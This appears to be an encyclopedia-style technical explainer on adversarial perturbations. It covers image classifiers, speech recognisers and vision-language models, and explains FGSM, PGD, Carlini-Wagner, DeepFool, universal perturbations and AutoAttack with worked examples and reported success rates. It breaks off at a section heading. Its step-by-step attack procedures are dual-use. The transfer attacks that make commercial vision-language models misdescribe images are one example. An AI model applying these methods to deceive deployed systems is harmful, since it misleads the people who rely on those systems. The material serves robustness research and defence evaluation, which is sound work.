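# Adversarial perturbations against image classifiers and speech recognisers

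## What is an adversarial perturbation, and which systems does it fool?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, recording or other input that an attacker computes to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, or a specific answer the attacker has chosen. The changed input is called an adversarial example. To a person, it looks or sounds much like the original, and the person's answer stays the same. Researchers study such inputs in adversarial machine learning, the field that covers attacks on learned models and defences against them. Image classifiers, which name what a picture shows, and speech recognisers, which turn a recording into text, have been two of the field's main test cases.

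In the standard image example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network built at Google, classified correctly. They moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's internal scale is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture a gibbon with high confidence (recounted in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019).

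For speech, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network. They took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, picked ten wrong transcripts at random for each, and computed a faint sound to add to the recording for each transcript. DeepSpeech returned exactly the chosen transcript every time. The added sound peaked on average 31 decibels below the recording, roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. In both experiments the attackers knew the model's parameters and fed it the altered file directly, without a camera or microphone.

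### The formal definition

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel in each colour channel. A classifier takes that list, x, computes a score for each label in a fixed set, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Its output, f(x), is the label with the highest probability.

The loss is a number that measures how badly those probabilities fit a given label. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.1 gives about 2.3. During training, engineers adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on a fixed set of images, whereas an attacker adjusts the image and leaves the parameters unchanged.

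Both need the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each adjustable number changes. If the entry for one pixel is +2, then brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. A single backward pass through the network yields the entries for all the pixels together, so the attacker finds out in one computation which way to push each of them. (The fast gradient sign method, which turned the panda into a gibbon, uses only the plus or minus sign of each entry.)

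Write y for the correct label, δ for the perturbation and ε for the perturbation budget, the largest perturbation the attacker may use. An adversarial example is then an input x + δ that satisfies

- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and
- f(x + δ) ≠ y in an untargeted attack, or f(x + δ) = t in a targeted attack, where t is the label that the attacker has chosen.

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers. An untargeted attacker searches for such an input by raising the loss for y as far as the budget allows, and a targeted attacker does so by lowering the loss for t. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out the targeted search in this form, adding the condition that every pixel stays within its legal range. The slope of the loss guides the attacker's search, but a higher loss does not guarantee success, because the answer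 changes only when another label becomes more probable than the correct one. If the probability of "panda" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, the answer is still "panda".

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) instead fixed the outcome, f(x + δ) = t, and looked for the smallest δ that produces it. Such experiments measure average distortion, whereas experiments with a fixed budget measure the error rate at a given ε, so readers cannot compare the two figures directly.

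Most of the literature on images measures perturbations with the L-infinity or L2 norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same perturbations in opposite order, so a value of ε means little unless the norm is known. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Shifting each of them by 0.007 gives a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.007 and an L2 norm of about 2.7. Changing only one number, from 0 to 1, gives a perturbation for which both norms equal 1. This second perturbation is smaller than the first by the L2 norm but more than a hundred times larger by the L-infinity norm.

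The choice of ε also depends on the data. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed an ε of 0.25, reasoning that each pixel records little more than ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits easily. In a photograph, the same ε would let every pixel shift by up to 64 brightness levels out of 255.

The formula uses the norm in place of a human judgement that the right answer has not changed. This is easy to defend for very small perturbations of images, because an 8-bit file discards any difference finer than one part in 255, and a difference that small should not change a classifier's answer. It is harder to defend for sound. Human hearing is far more sensitive at some frequencies than at others, and a loud sound can mask a quiet one, so a perturbation with a small L-infinity norm may still be audible, as Liu,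 Innuganti and Yan (2026) point out in *GhostPrefix*. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless used a decibel version of the L-infinity norm, which compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An untargeted attack on a classifier with a thousand labels succeeds if it produces any of the 999 wrong ones, while a targeted attack must produce one particular label. The gap is wider for speech because a recogniser can output any string of words. An untargeted attack that counts any change to the transcript as success is therefore almost useless. Carlini and Wagner observe that an attacker gains little by making a system misspell "sentence" as "sentense". Researchers working on speech therefore either count how many words an untargeted attack causes the system to get wrong or require the attack to produce a particular transcript.

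Most papers on images and speech use "targeted" only for attacks in which the attacker chooses the wrong output, but the word has another meaning in the older security literature. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls an attack targeted if it is directed at particular inputs, such as those of one user, and "error-specific" if it needs one particular wrong answer. By this definition, an attack that stops a system from recognising one employee's face is targeted even if any wrong name will do.

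Attacks differ in the attacker's access to the model as well as in their goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be probabilities or just an answer, or sees nothing at all. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as also having the training data, and describes a range of "gray-box" cases between white-box and black-box. Computing gradients does not require the training data, however. For example, OpenAI released its Whisper speech recognition models without their training data, and anyone who downloads one can compute its gradients.

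Researchers assume white-box access to test how a system performs in the worst case, and the assumption is realistic when a product runs on a published model. Black-box attackers tend to know more than the term implies. Biggio and Roli note that someone attacking an animal classifier knows, without inside information, that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals.

Attackers do not always use the most sophisticated methods available to them. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fraudulent copies of genuine websites). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images by simple means, and none appeared to have used optimisation.

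### How a speech recogniser turns sound into text

The same definition applies to speech recognition, with f(x) as the transcript. A speech recogniser takes more steps than an image classifier to get from x to f(x), and an attacker has to work backwards through all of them.

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements called the waveform. Speech is usually recorded at 16,000 measurements per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. The recogniser cuts the waveform into short frames. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe overlapping frames that last 25 milliseconds and start every 10 milliseconds. DeepSpeech, as Carlini and Wagner describe it, uses 50 frames per second.

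For each frame, the system computes the sound's energy in a set of frequency bands. These energies form one column of a spectrogram. Many recognisers space the bands on the mel scale, which follows human pitch perception by using narrow bands for low frequencies and wide ones for high, and then take logarithms. Others, including DeepSpeech, also convert the results into cepstral features, a shorter list of numbers that summarises the overall shape of the frame's spectrum.

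A neural network then processes the frames in order. In a recogniser like DeepSpeech, it outputs probabilities for each frame, one for each letter, one for the space, and one for a special symbol that stands for no character. The last step, decoding, turns these probabilities into text.

Decoding is difficult because there are more frames than letters, and nobody has marked in the training recordings where each letter begins. An average English word in conversation lasts about a quarter of a second, which makes 25 frames of 10 milliseconds for about five letters. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Graves et al. (2006) introduced, deals with both difficulties. The network assigns one symbol to every frame, and a fixed rule then shortens the result by first merging repeated symbols and then deleting a special symbol called the blank. The blank allows for silence and also protects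 double letters. Without a blank between the two n's, a run of frames for "dinner" would collapse to "diner".

Many frame-by-frame sequences, called alignments, shorten to the same text. CTC scores a transcript by adding up the probabilities of all its alignments. Suppose a recording has two frames, the only symbols are "a" and the blank, and the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.7 in the second.

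| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Probability | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | a |
| a | blank | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | a |
| blank | a | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | a |
| blank | blank | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | (empty) |

The transcript "a" has a probability of 0.42 + 0.18 + 0.28 = 0.88, which can also be calculated as 1 − 0.4 × 0.3. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, about 0.13. The loss for the empty transcript is about 2.1, and an attacker who wanted the recogniser to output nothing would look for a perturbation that lowers it. Real recordings have far too many alignments to list, but dynamic programming computes the sum without listing them.

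The same toy case shows why the decoder matters to an attacker. Suppose the perturbation lowers the probability of "a" to 0.4 in both frames. The most likely single alignment is now two blanks, at 0.36. A greedy decoder takes the most likely symbol in each frame, so it outputs nothing and the attack succeeds. But the transcript "a" has a total probability of 0.64, spread over three alignments. A decoder that adds the probabilities of alignments with the same transcript, as beam search does for the most promising candidates, outputs "a", so the same perturbation fails against it.

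CTC multiplies the frame probabilities because it treats the symbol in each frame as independent of the others once the audio is given. It therefore doesn't learn which letters or words tend to follow one another, so engineers usually add a separate language model. Encoder-decoder recognisers don't make this assumption. In Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of speech, an encoder turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder generates the transcript one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on the audio, the tokens already generated, and a few control tokens at the start that set, for instance, whether the model transcribes or translates (*Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings*, 2025).

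The loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the correct tokens, with no per-frame letter probabilities or alignments to add up. If an attacker causes a wrong token early in the transcript, the model uses that token to help predict every later one. A more recent family of recognisers passes the encoder's output to a large language model, which writes the text. Liu and colleagues give SALMONN and Qwen-Audio as examples.

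These designs differ, but in all of them every step from the waveform to the loss has a usable gradient, which an attacker needs. This includes the conversion to cepstral features, which earlier researchers had found hard to pass gradients through. Carlini and Wagner computed the gradient back to the individual samples of the recording.

### Word error rate

Engineers judge a speech recogniser by its word error rate (WER). This is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the correct transcript into the recogniser's, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a recogniser made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion on a 13-word telephone utterance, so its WER was 10/13, or 76.9%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. If someone says "yes" and the system writes "guess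 it is", one substitution and two insertions for one correct word give a WER of 300%.

Even without an attacker, speech recognisers' error rates vary greatly with the material. Jurafsky and Martin list 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% for telephone calls between strangers and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones, all from strong systems of around 2023 and 2024. A rise of ten percentage points under attack would therefore be much more serious for the audiobooks than for the dinner parties.

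Word error rate (WER) gives every word the same weight, so it is a reasonable measure of an untargeted attack but a poor measure of a targeted one. Changing "do not open the door" to "do now open the door" produces an error rate of 20%, though it reverses the meaning. Carlini and Wagner therefore counted an attack as successful only when the output matched the chosen phrase exactly.

WER is also hard for an attacker to optimise because it changes in jumps. A slight change to the waveform usually leaves every transcribed word the same, so the gradient of WER is zero. WER is the task loss, the measure by which people judge the system, but an attacker who wants to use gradients has to optimise a surrogate loss instead, such as the CTC loss. Houdini, the 2017 method of Cisse, Adi, Neverova and Keshet, is a surrogate designed to stay closer to the task loss.

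### From spam filters to deep networks

People fooled learned classifiers well before anyone fooled a deep network. NIST traces the idea back to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email would get it past a linear filter (one that adds up a weight for each word) while keeping the message readable. Spammers were doing much the same by hand, misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of legitimate mail. Biggio and Roli complain, with some justification, that much later work dates the field from 2014 and rediscovers earlier results. By 2013, when *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* first appeared, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) had already used gradients to defeat non-linear classifiers, including small neural networks, that screened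 PDF files for malicious code. They required the attacker to stay within a maximum distance of the original file, which is effectively a perturbation budget.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues discovered that changes people could hardly see caused deep networks, by then the best image classifiers available, to misclassify images. They named the altered images adversarial examples. They found a misclassified near-copy for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Until then, it had seemed safe to assume that a network which recognises a picture also recognises its near-copies. They got AlexNet, the network that had made deep learning famous in computer vision, to label a varied set of pictures as ostriches, though it had classified the originals correctly. The average distortion was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two brightness levels out of 255.

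Random noise does not have this effect. On one small network for handwritten digits, computed perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 made the network misread every digit. Random noise nearly twice that size caused no errors, and noise five times that size caused errors on 5% of the digits. Some of the perturbed images also fooled networks trained separately on different pictures, which suggested that the weakness was not specific to one training run.

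Later research has found the same weakness in models for text, video and malware detection as well as sound. Theorists are still studying its causes, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examines the question for the broad family of image networks that includes AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Newer speech recognisers are also vulnerable. Liu and colleagues attacked 13 widely used open models, both CTC and encoder-decoder designs, and raised the word error rate to 118%. When they tried to produce a transcript of their choice, they succeeded in 93.4% of attempts. Their attack only loosely fits the definition, because it leaves the speech unchanged and places about one second of computed sound in front of it. A listener can hear this sound but has no reason to suspect it, since it is shaped to resemble a notification tone or a car horn. The result is strong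 evidence that an attacker can still steer current recognisers with computed audio, but weaker evidence that changes as faint as those Carlini and Wagner added to their recordings would still work.

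## How is a perturbation computed against an image classifier?

An attacker uses the gradient to look for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. This optimisation problem is too hard to solve exactly for a large network, because the loss depends in a complicated way on more than a hundred thousand pixel values. Attackers therefore solve a simpler problem that approximates it near the original image. Most of the progress since 2014 has come from recomputing the gradient more often to correct the approximation, and from choosing a better loss.

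### One step along the gradient

Over a short distance, a smooth function behaves almost like a straight line. If g is the gradient of the loss L at the image x, then for a small perturbation δ

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The first term is fixed, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as the budget allows. The best way to do that depends on the norm.

With an L-infinity budget, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever happens to the other pixels. Its contribution is largest when it moves the full distance in the direction of its gradient entry, which gives

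δ = ε · sign(g)

and a predicted rise in the loss of ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. Even pixels that barely affect the loss move by the full ε, because under this norm moving them costs nothing extra.

With an L2 budget, the pixels share one allowance, and a large change to one leaves less for the rest. The attacker does best by changing each pixel in proportion to its effect:

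δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The predicted rise is now ε‖g‖₂, the largest possible for a perturbation of this length, because the sum is greatest when δ points in the same direction as g. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this step as "Fast Gradient L2".

A classifier for three-pixel images illustrates both steps. It multiplies the pixels by the weights (1, −2, 0.5), adds the results, and answers "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.8), the score is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.5, so the answer is A. The loss for A rises as the score falls, so the attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. With an L-infinity budget of 0.2, the input becomes (0.3, 0.4, 0.6), the score becomes 0.3 − 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.2, and the answer changes to B. The score has dropped by 0.7, which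 is 0.2 times the sum of the absolute weights, 3.5.

That perturbation has an L2 length of about 0.35. An attacker limited only to the same L2 length would change the pixels by about −0.15, +0.30 and −0.08. This would lower the score further, to −0.29, but the change to the second pixel would exceed the L-infinity budget.

For a linear classifier, the straight-line formula gives the score exactly, so no perturbation within the budget can move the score further toward the wrong class than FGSM's. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%. At ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%.

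For a deep network the formula is only an approximation, but it was good enough in the first experiments. On the full MNIST set, at the same ε, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a shallow classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they raised the error rate to 87.15% at ε = 0.1, with pixel values rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5. The networks in these 2014 experiments are now obsolete, but the method still takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

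A targeted attacker instead subtracts the sign of the gradient of the loss for the chosen label. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) targeted the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the image.

They also found that a larger budget does little to strengthen FGSM's single step. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate stayed between 63% and 69% as the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255. The gradient describes the slope at the starting point, but the slope changes over a long step, so much of the extra movement is wasted or even counterproductive.

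### Many small steps

The remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient again and repeat. In the basic iterative method, Kurakin and colleagues changed every pixel by one brightness level per step and clipped any total change larger than ε. For an ε of 16 levels, they took 20 steps. The table shows the accuracy of Inception v3, a Google image network with ordinary training, under their attacks, which targeted the least likely label. Its accuracy without an attack was about 78%.

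| Budget ε (levels out of 255) | Accuracy after one step | Accuracy after many steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% |

When the perturbation is computed in small steps, a larger budget makes the attack more effective. The choice of loss also mattered. When Kurakin and colleagues used the same number of steps to move away from the correct label, the classifier was still 25.9% accurate at ε = 16.

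Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random start to this procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the field's main tool. One run goes as follows:

1. The attacker picks a random perturbation within the budget and adds it to the image.
2. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at the new point.
3. Every pixel moves by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
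4. If the result lies outside the budget, the attacker replaces it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

For an L-infinity budget, projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. If a pixel started at 0.50 and ε is 0.03, projection moves a value of 0.54 back to 0.53. For an L2 budget, projection scales down the whole perturbation when its length exceeds the budget, so a perturbation of length 1.25 under a budget of 1 is multiplied by 0.8. In both cases, pixel values must also stay within the valid range for an image.

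The method is called descent, although it increases the loss, because it is ordinary gradient descent applied to the negative of the loss. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, their hardest test used 20 steps of 2 brightness levels with a budget of 8. The steps add up to more than the budget, so a pixel's value can reach the edge of its allowed range and then move back toward the other side.

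Random starts matter because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and a climb from one starting point reaches only one of them. To check whether an attacker might therefore miss a much higher peak nearby, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The peaks lay far apart, but all had almost the same height. The researchers conjectured from this that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist, and the experiment covered only a handful of images from two small datasets.

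Running an attack from more starting points and for more steps still makes it more effective against networks trained to resist attack. On one such network for MNIST, a single run of 40 steps reduced accuracy to 93.2%, while 20 runs of 100 steps reduced it to 89.3%.

An attack with 20 steps takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM, and restarts multiply that again. This is still fast enough to test thousands of images and to generate new adversarial examples throughout training, which is how engineers harden networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

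### The smallest change that works

PGD takes the budget as given. Szegedy and colleagues had instead searched for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising a weighted sum of its size and the target label's loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the idea and reworked each part. Their L2 attack looks for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

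where f measures how far the image still is from getting the target label, and c sets the balance between the two terms. For f they used the logits, the raw scores that a network computes before it converts them into probabilities. If Zᵢ is the logit of label i and t is the target, then

f = max( (largest Zᵢ among the other labels) − Zₜ , −κ )

Suppose the panda image from the first section gets a logit of 7 for "panda" and 4 for "gibbon", the target. Then f is 3, and it falls to zero as the two logits become equal. With κ = 0, f can't fall any further, so after that only a smaller perturbation improves the objective. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until the gibbon logit exceeds the panda logit by 5. The resulting perturbation is larger, and the network misclassifies the image more confidently.

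Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f, and the choice changed the size of the resulting perturbations by up to a factor of three. The usual training loss, which most earlier work had used, performed worst. It depends on the probabilities, which hardly change while the original class has a high probability and then change abruptly. They measured a gradient about half a million times larger near the adversarial example than near the original image. Any c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when the size of the perturbation should count. The logits change almost linearly between the two images, so a single c works throughout when f is based on them.

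The best value of c differs from image to image. If c is too small, the search shrinks the perturbation to nothing and the label never changes, and if it is too large, the search moves directly toward the new label regardless of the perturbation's size. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that produces the new label usually gives nearly the best result, and they used binary search to find it.

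They also needed to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. They instead wrote each pixel of the new image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every w, and optimised w. They then rounded each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels, a step most earlier work had skipped. Their perturbations were so small that rounding could undo them. When it did, they adjusted one pixel at a time until the attack worked again.

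The L-infinity norm needs a different first term, because its gradient acts only on the most-changed pixel. Reducing that pixel's change makes another pixel the most changed, and the search alternates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every pixel change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% whenever all changes were below it.

They tested targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, again with Inception v3. For a randomly chosen label, FGSM succeeded on 2% of the images. The iterative sign method succeeded on 99%, with an average L-infinity norm of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the new attack succeeded on 100%, with an average of 0.006. The paper states that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one brightness level, is enough to produce any desired label. The averages it reports for the new attack are slightly larger: about one and a half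 levels (0.006) for a random label and about two and a half (0.01) for the least likely label. For untargeted attacks the average was one level, and FGSM did as well as the other two methods.

The attack is slow. For each image, the most thorough runs used 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, although about a tenth of those steps usually sufficed. Carlini and Wagner estimated that the attack was 10 times slower than the iterative sign method and up to 100 times slower than others, but it never took more than a few minutes per image. Researchers use it when they want the least distortion or a confident wrong answer, or when a network's probabilities yield no usable gradient. Carlini and Wagner originally developed it for the last case. A defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, largely because it pushed the probabilities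 so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients rounded to zero. Their attack used the logits instead and succeeded every time. They later applied the same approach to speech.

The smallest change can be estimated faster using geometry. In the three-pixel example, the inputs with a score of exactly zero form a plane, and the shortest path to label B is perpendicular to it. The distance to the plane is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, 0.5 / 2.29, or about 0.22. The perturbation (−0.10, +0.19, −0.05) covers this distance, which is well under the 0.35 that the sign step covered.

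*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies this calculation to deep networks, whose boundaries between labels are curved. In each round, it treats the network as linear around the current image, computes the distance to the boundary with every rival label, and moves the image to the nearest boundary. It repeats this until the label changes. The search tends to stop exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool enlarges the final perturbation by 2% to push the image across. The method is untargeted, since the nearest boundary determines the wrong label, and it does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

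On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.19% of the image's own, compared with 4.7% for FGSM, but took 0.8 seconds to compute instead of 0.08. The length comparison favours DeepFool, which could fit the size to each image, while FGSM used one ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of it. It also measured L2 length, which DeepFool minimises, whereas FGSM is an L-infinity method. The comparison with the older method of Szegedy and colleagues is fairer, because that method also minimises L2 length. On one CIFAR-10 network, the two found perturbations of nearly the same size, but DeepFool needed 1.1 seconds per image and the older method more than 50. DeepFool is therefore most useful for comparing how far typical images lie from a classifier's boundaries. The Carlini-Wagner attack is better where the exact minimum matters, because its untargeted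 perturbations were about a third as long as DeepFool's in the ImageNet tests.

### One perturbation for many images

All these methods compute a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) tested whether one fixed perturbation could fool a network on most photographs. The researchers started with a perturbation of zero and went through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change an image's label, they used DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would change it, then projected the total back into the budget. They repeated passes through the set until the perturbation fooled the network on as many images as they wanted.

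One perturbation was computed for each of six networks, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs and an L-infinity budget of 10 levels out of 255. On 50,000 photographs not used in the computation, the perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, 500 training photographs, fewer than the number of classes, were enough to compute a perturbation that changed more than 30% of the labels. These rates count all changed labels, including some on images that the network had already misclassified.

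The attacker does not choose the new label, but most images ended up with one of a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. Shuffling the training photographs produced a different perturbation that also worked, so each network has many such perturbations.

A universal perturbation takes far longer to compute than any single adversarial example, but the attacker then only has to add it to each new image. This suits cases where there is no time for a new computation, such as live video. The perturbation also has to be larger than one tailored to a single image. Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack averaged one brightness level on ImageNet, compared with the ten allowed here.

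### AutoAttack and the testing of classifiers

Testing a defence with a weak attack overestimates its robustness. In the years after 2017, researchers published many defences that withstood PGD but failed when others tuned the attack better. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced much of this overestimation to the use of a fixed step size and the ordinary training loss.

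Auto-PGD replaces the fixed step size with one that it adjusts during the run, so the attacker chooses only the number of steps. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, the first two checks come after steps 22 and 41. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped improving, Auto-PGD halves the step size and resumes from the best point found.

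The training loss has the same weakness that defensive distillation exploited. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 changes none of its answers, but it drives the probabilities to 0 and 1 and the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's loss, the difference of logits ratio, is unaffected by such scaling. It subtracts the highest other logit from the correct label's logit, divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and reverses the sign. If the correct label's logit is 10 and the next two are 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4, and it is the same for logits of 1,000, 800 and 500.

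AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss, untargeted.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the new loss, run once for each of the nine most likely wrong labels.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation by linearising the boundary, much as DeepFool does, with the same nine targets.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

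The three gradient-based attacks run for 100 steps per target. An image counts as correctly classified under attack only if all four attacks fail on it, so a defence that disables just one of them gains nothing. For example, one CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 81.3% on clean images. Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss only reduced this to 79.7%, which would suggest an almost invulnerable network, but the full set of attacks reduced it to 40.2%.

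Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic defences. In all but one case, it found a lower accuracy under attack than the model's paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They made no adjustments for individual defences, which makes the results comparable, but an attack designed for a particular defence may still succeed where AutoAttack fails. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence.

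### Models that take both images and text

Many current image-processing systems are vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. They have no fixed set of labels, so attackers need another way to specify the wrong answer, and most use a second image. In these models, a network called a vision encoder turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a language model writes the answer from the embedding and the question. If a photograph of a tank has nearly the same embedding as one of an ambulance, the language model will describe an ambulance.

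Zini, Addad and Kapusta attacked four open models this way in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026). They ran an iterative sign attack for 50 steps, with the squared difference between the two embeddings as the loss. The encoder contains between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in these models, so leaving out the language model saves most of the computation. For the untargeted version, they pushed the embedding away from its original value. They first added a little random noise, because the distance and its gradient are both zero at the original image.

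In one experiment, researchers paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target photographs and used a small language model to judge whether the descriptions matched. At a budget of 0.05, about 13 brightness levels out of 255, the untargeted attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. The targeted attack succeeded 41% of the time on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision.

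Zini and colleagues conclude that Phi-3.5-Vision is highly robust to targeted attacks, but their evidence is weak. The attack success rate stayed at about 2% even when they quadrupled the budget to 51 levels, a change that people would easily see. A budget that large should help any working attack, so the search may have got stuck, as PGD did on the models that Croce and Hein re-examined.

Attackers cannot compute gradients for commercial models, so they compute the perturbation on several open encoders at once and hope it also works on the target model. Success rates vary widely. In one setting of *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), the attack succeeded on 85% of images against GPT-4o and 76% against Gemini 2.0, but only 17% against Claude 3.5.

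The strongest recent results come from *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which attacked current models with a budget of 16 levels out of 255. An attack counted as successful if a language model rated the similarity between the captions of the adversarial image and the target image at 0.5 or more out of 1. Existing attacks of this kind start from random noise and need about 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through several encoders. Shahgir and colleagues trained a small network, SPARK, on 50,400 pairs of images to produce a good starting perturbation directly. On six open models, 50 steps from SPARK's starting point succeeded 63.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for 300 steps from a random one. SPARK's output alone succeeded 53.4% of the time, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

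With a stronger set of five encoders and 300 steps, they tested three commercial models with reasoning switched off or set low:

| Model | Success from a random start | Success from SPARK's start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.1% | 72.1% |

Claude was the hardest of the three to fool in the 2025 results and the easiest here. The attacks and the scoring differ, so this does not show that Claude has become weaker, but it suggests that a low success rate for one attack is a poor predictor of the rate for another. The rates also depend on the pictures. On ObjectNet, a different collection of object photographs, even the SPARK version succeeded only 17.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Sol.

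Universal perturbations also work on these models, though *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that they transfer less well to a different collection of images than to a different model. All these attacks on commercial systems need much larger changes than the one or two brightness levels that fool a classifier whose gradients the attacker can compute. When Shahgir and colleagues halved the maximum change from 16 brightness levels to 8, the success rate of the standard 300-step attack on the open models fell from 61.6% to 22.5%.

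## Why can so small a change alter the answer?

The success of gradient-based attacks does not explain why the models are vulnerable. Szegedy and colleagues first suspected that deep networks are so non-linear that the inputs they misclassify form tiny pockets. These pockets would be too rare to turn up in a test set, but scattered so densely that one lies close to every image. Other researchers have since proposed simpler causes. None is generally accepted, and several may operate at once.

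### Many small changes add up

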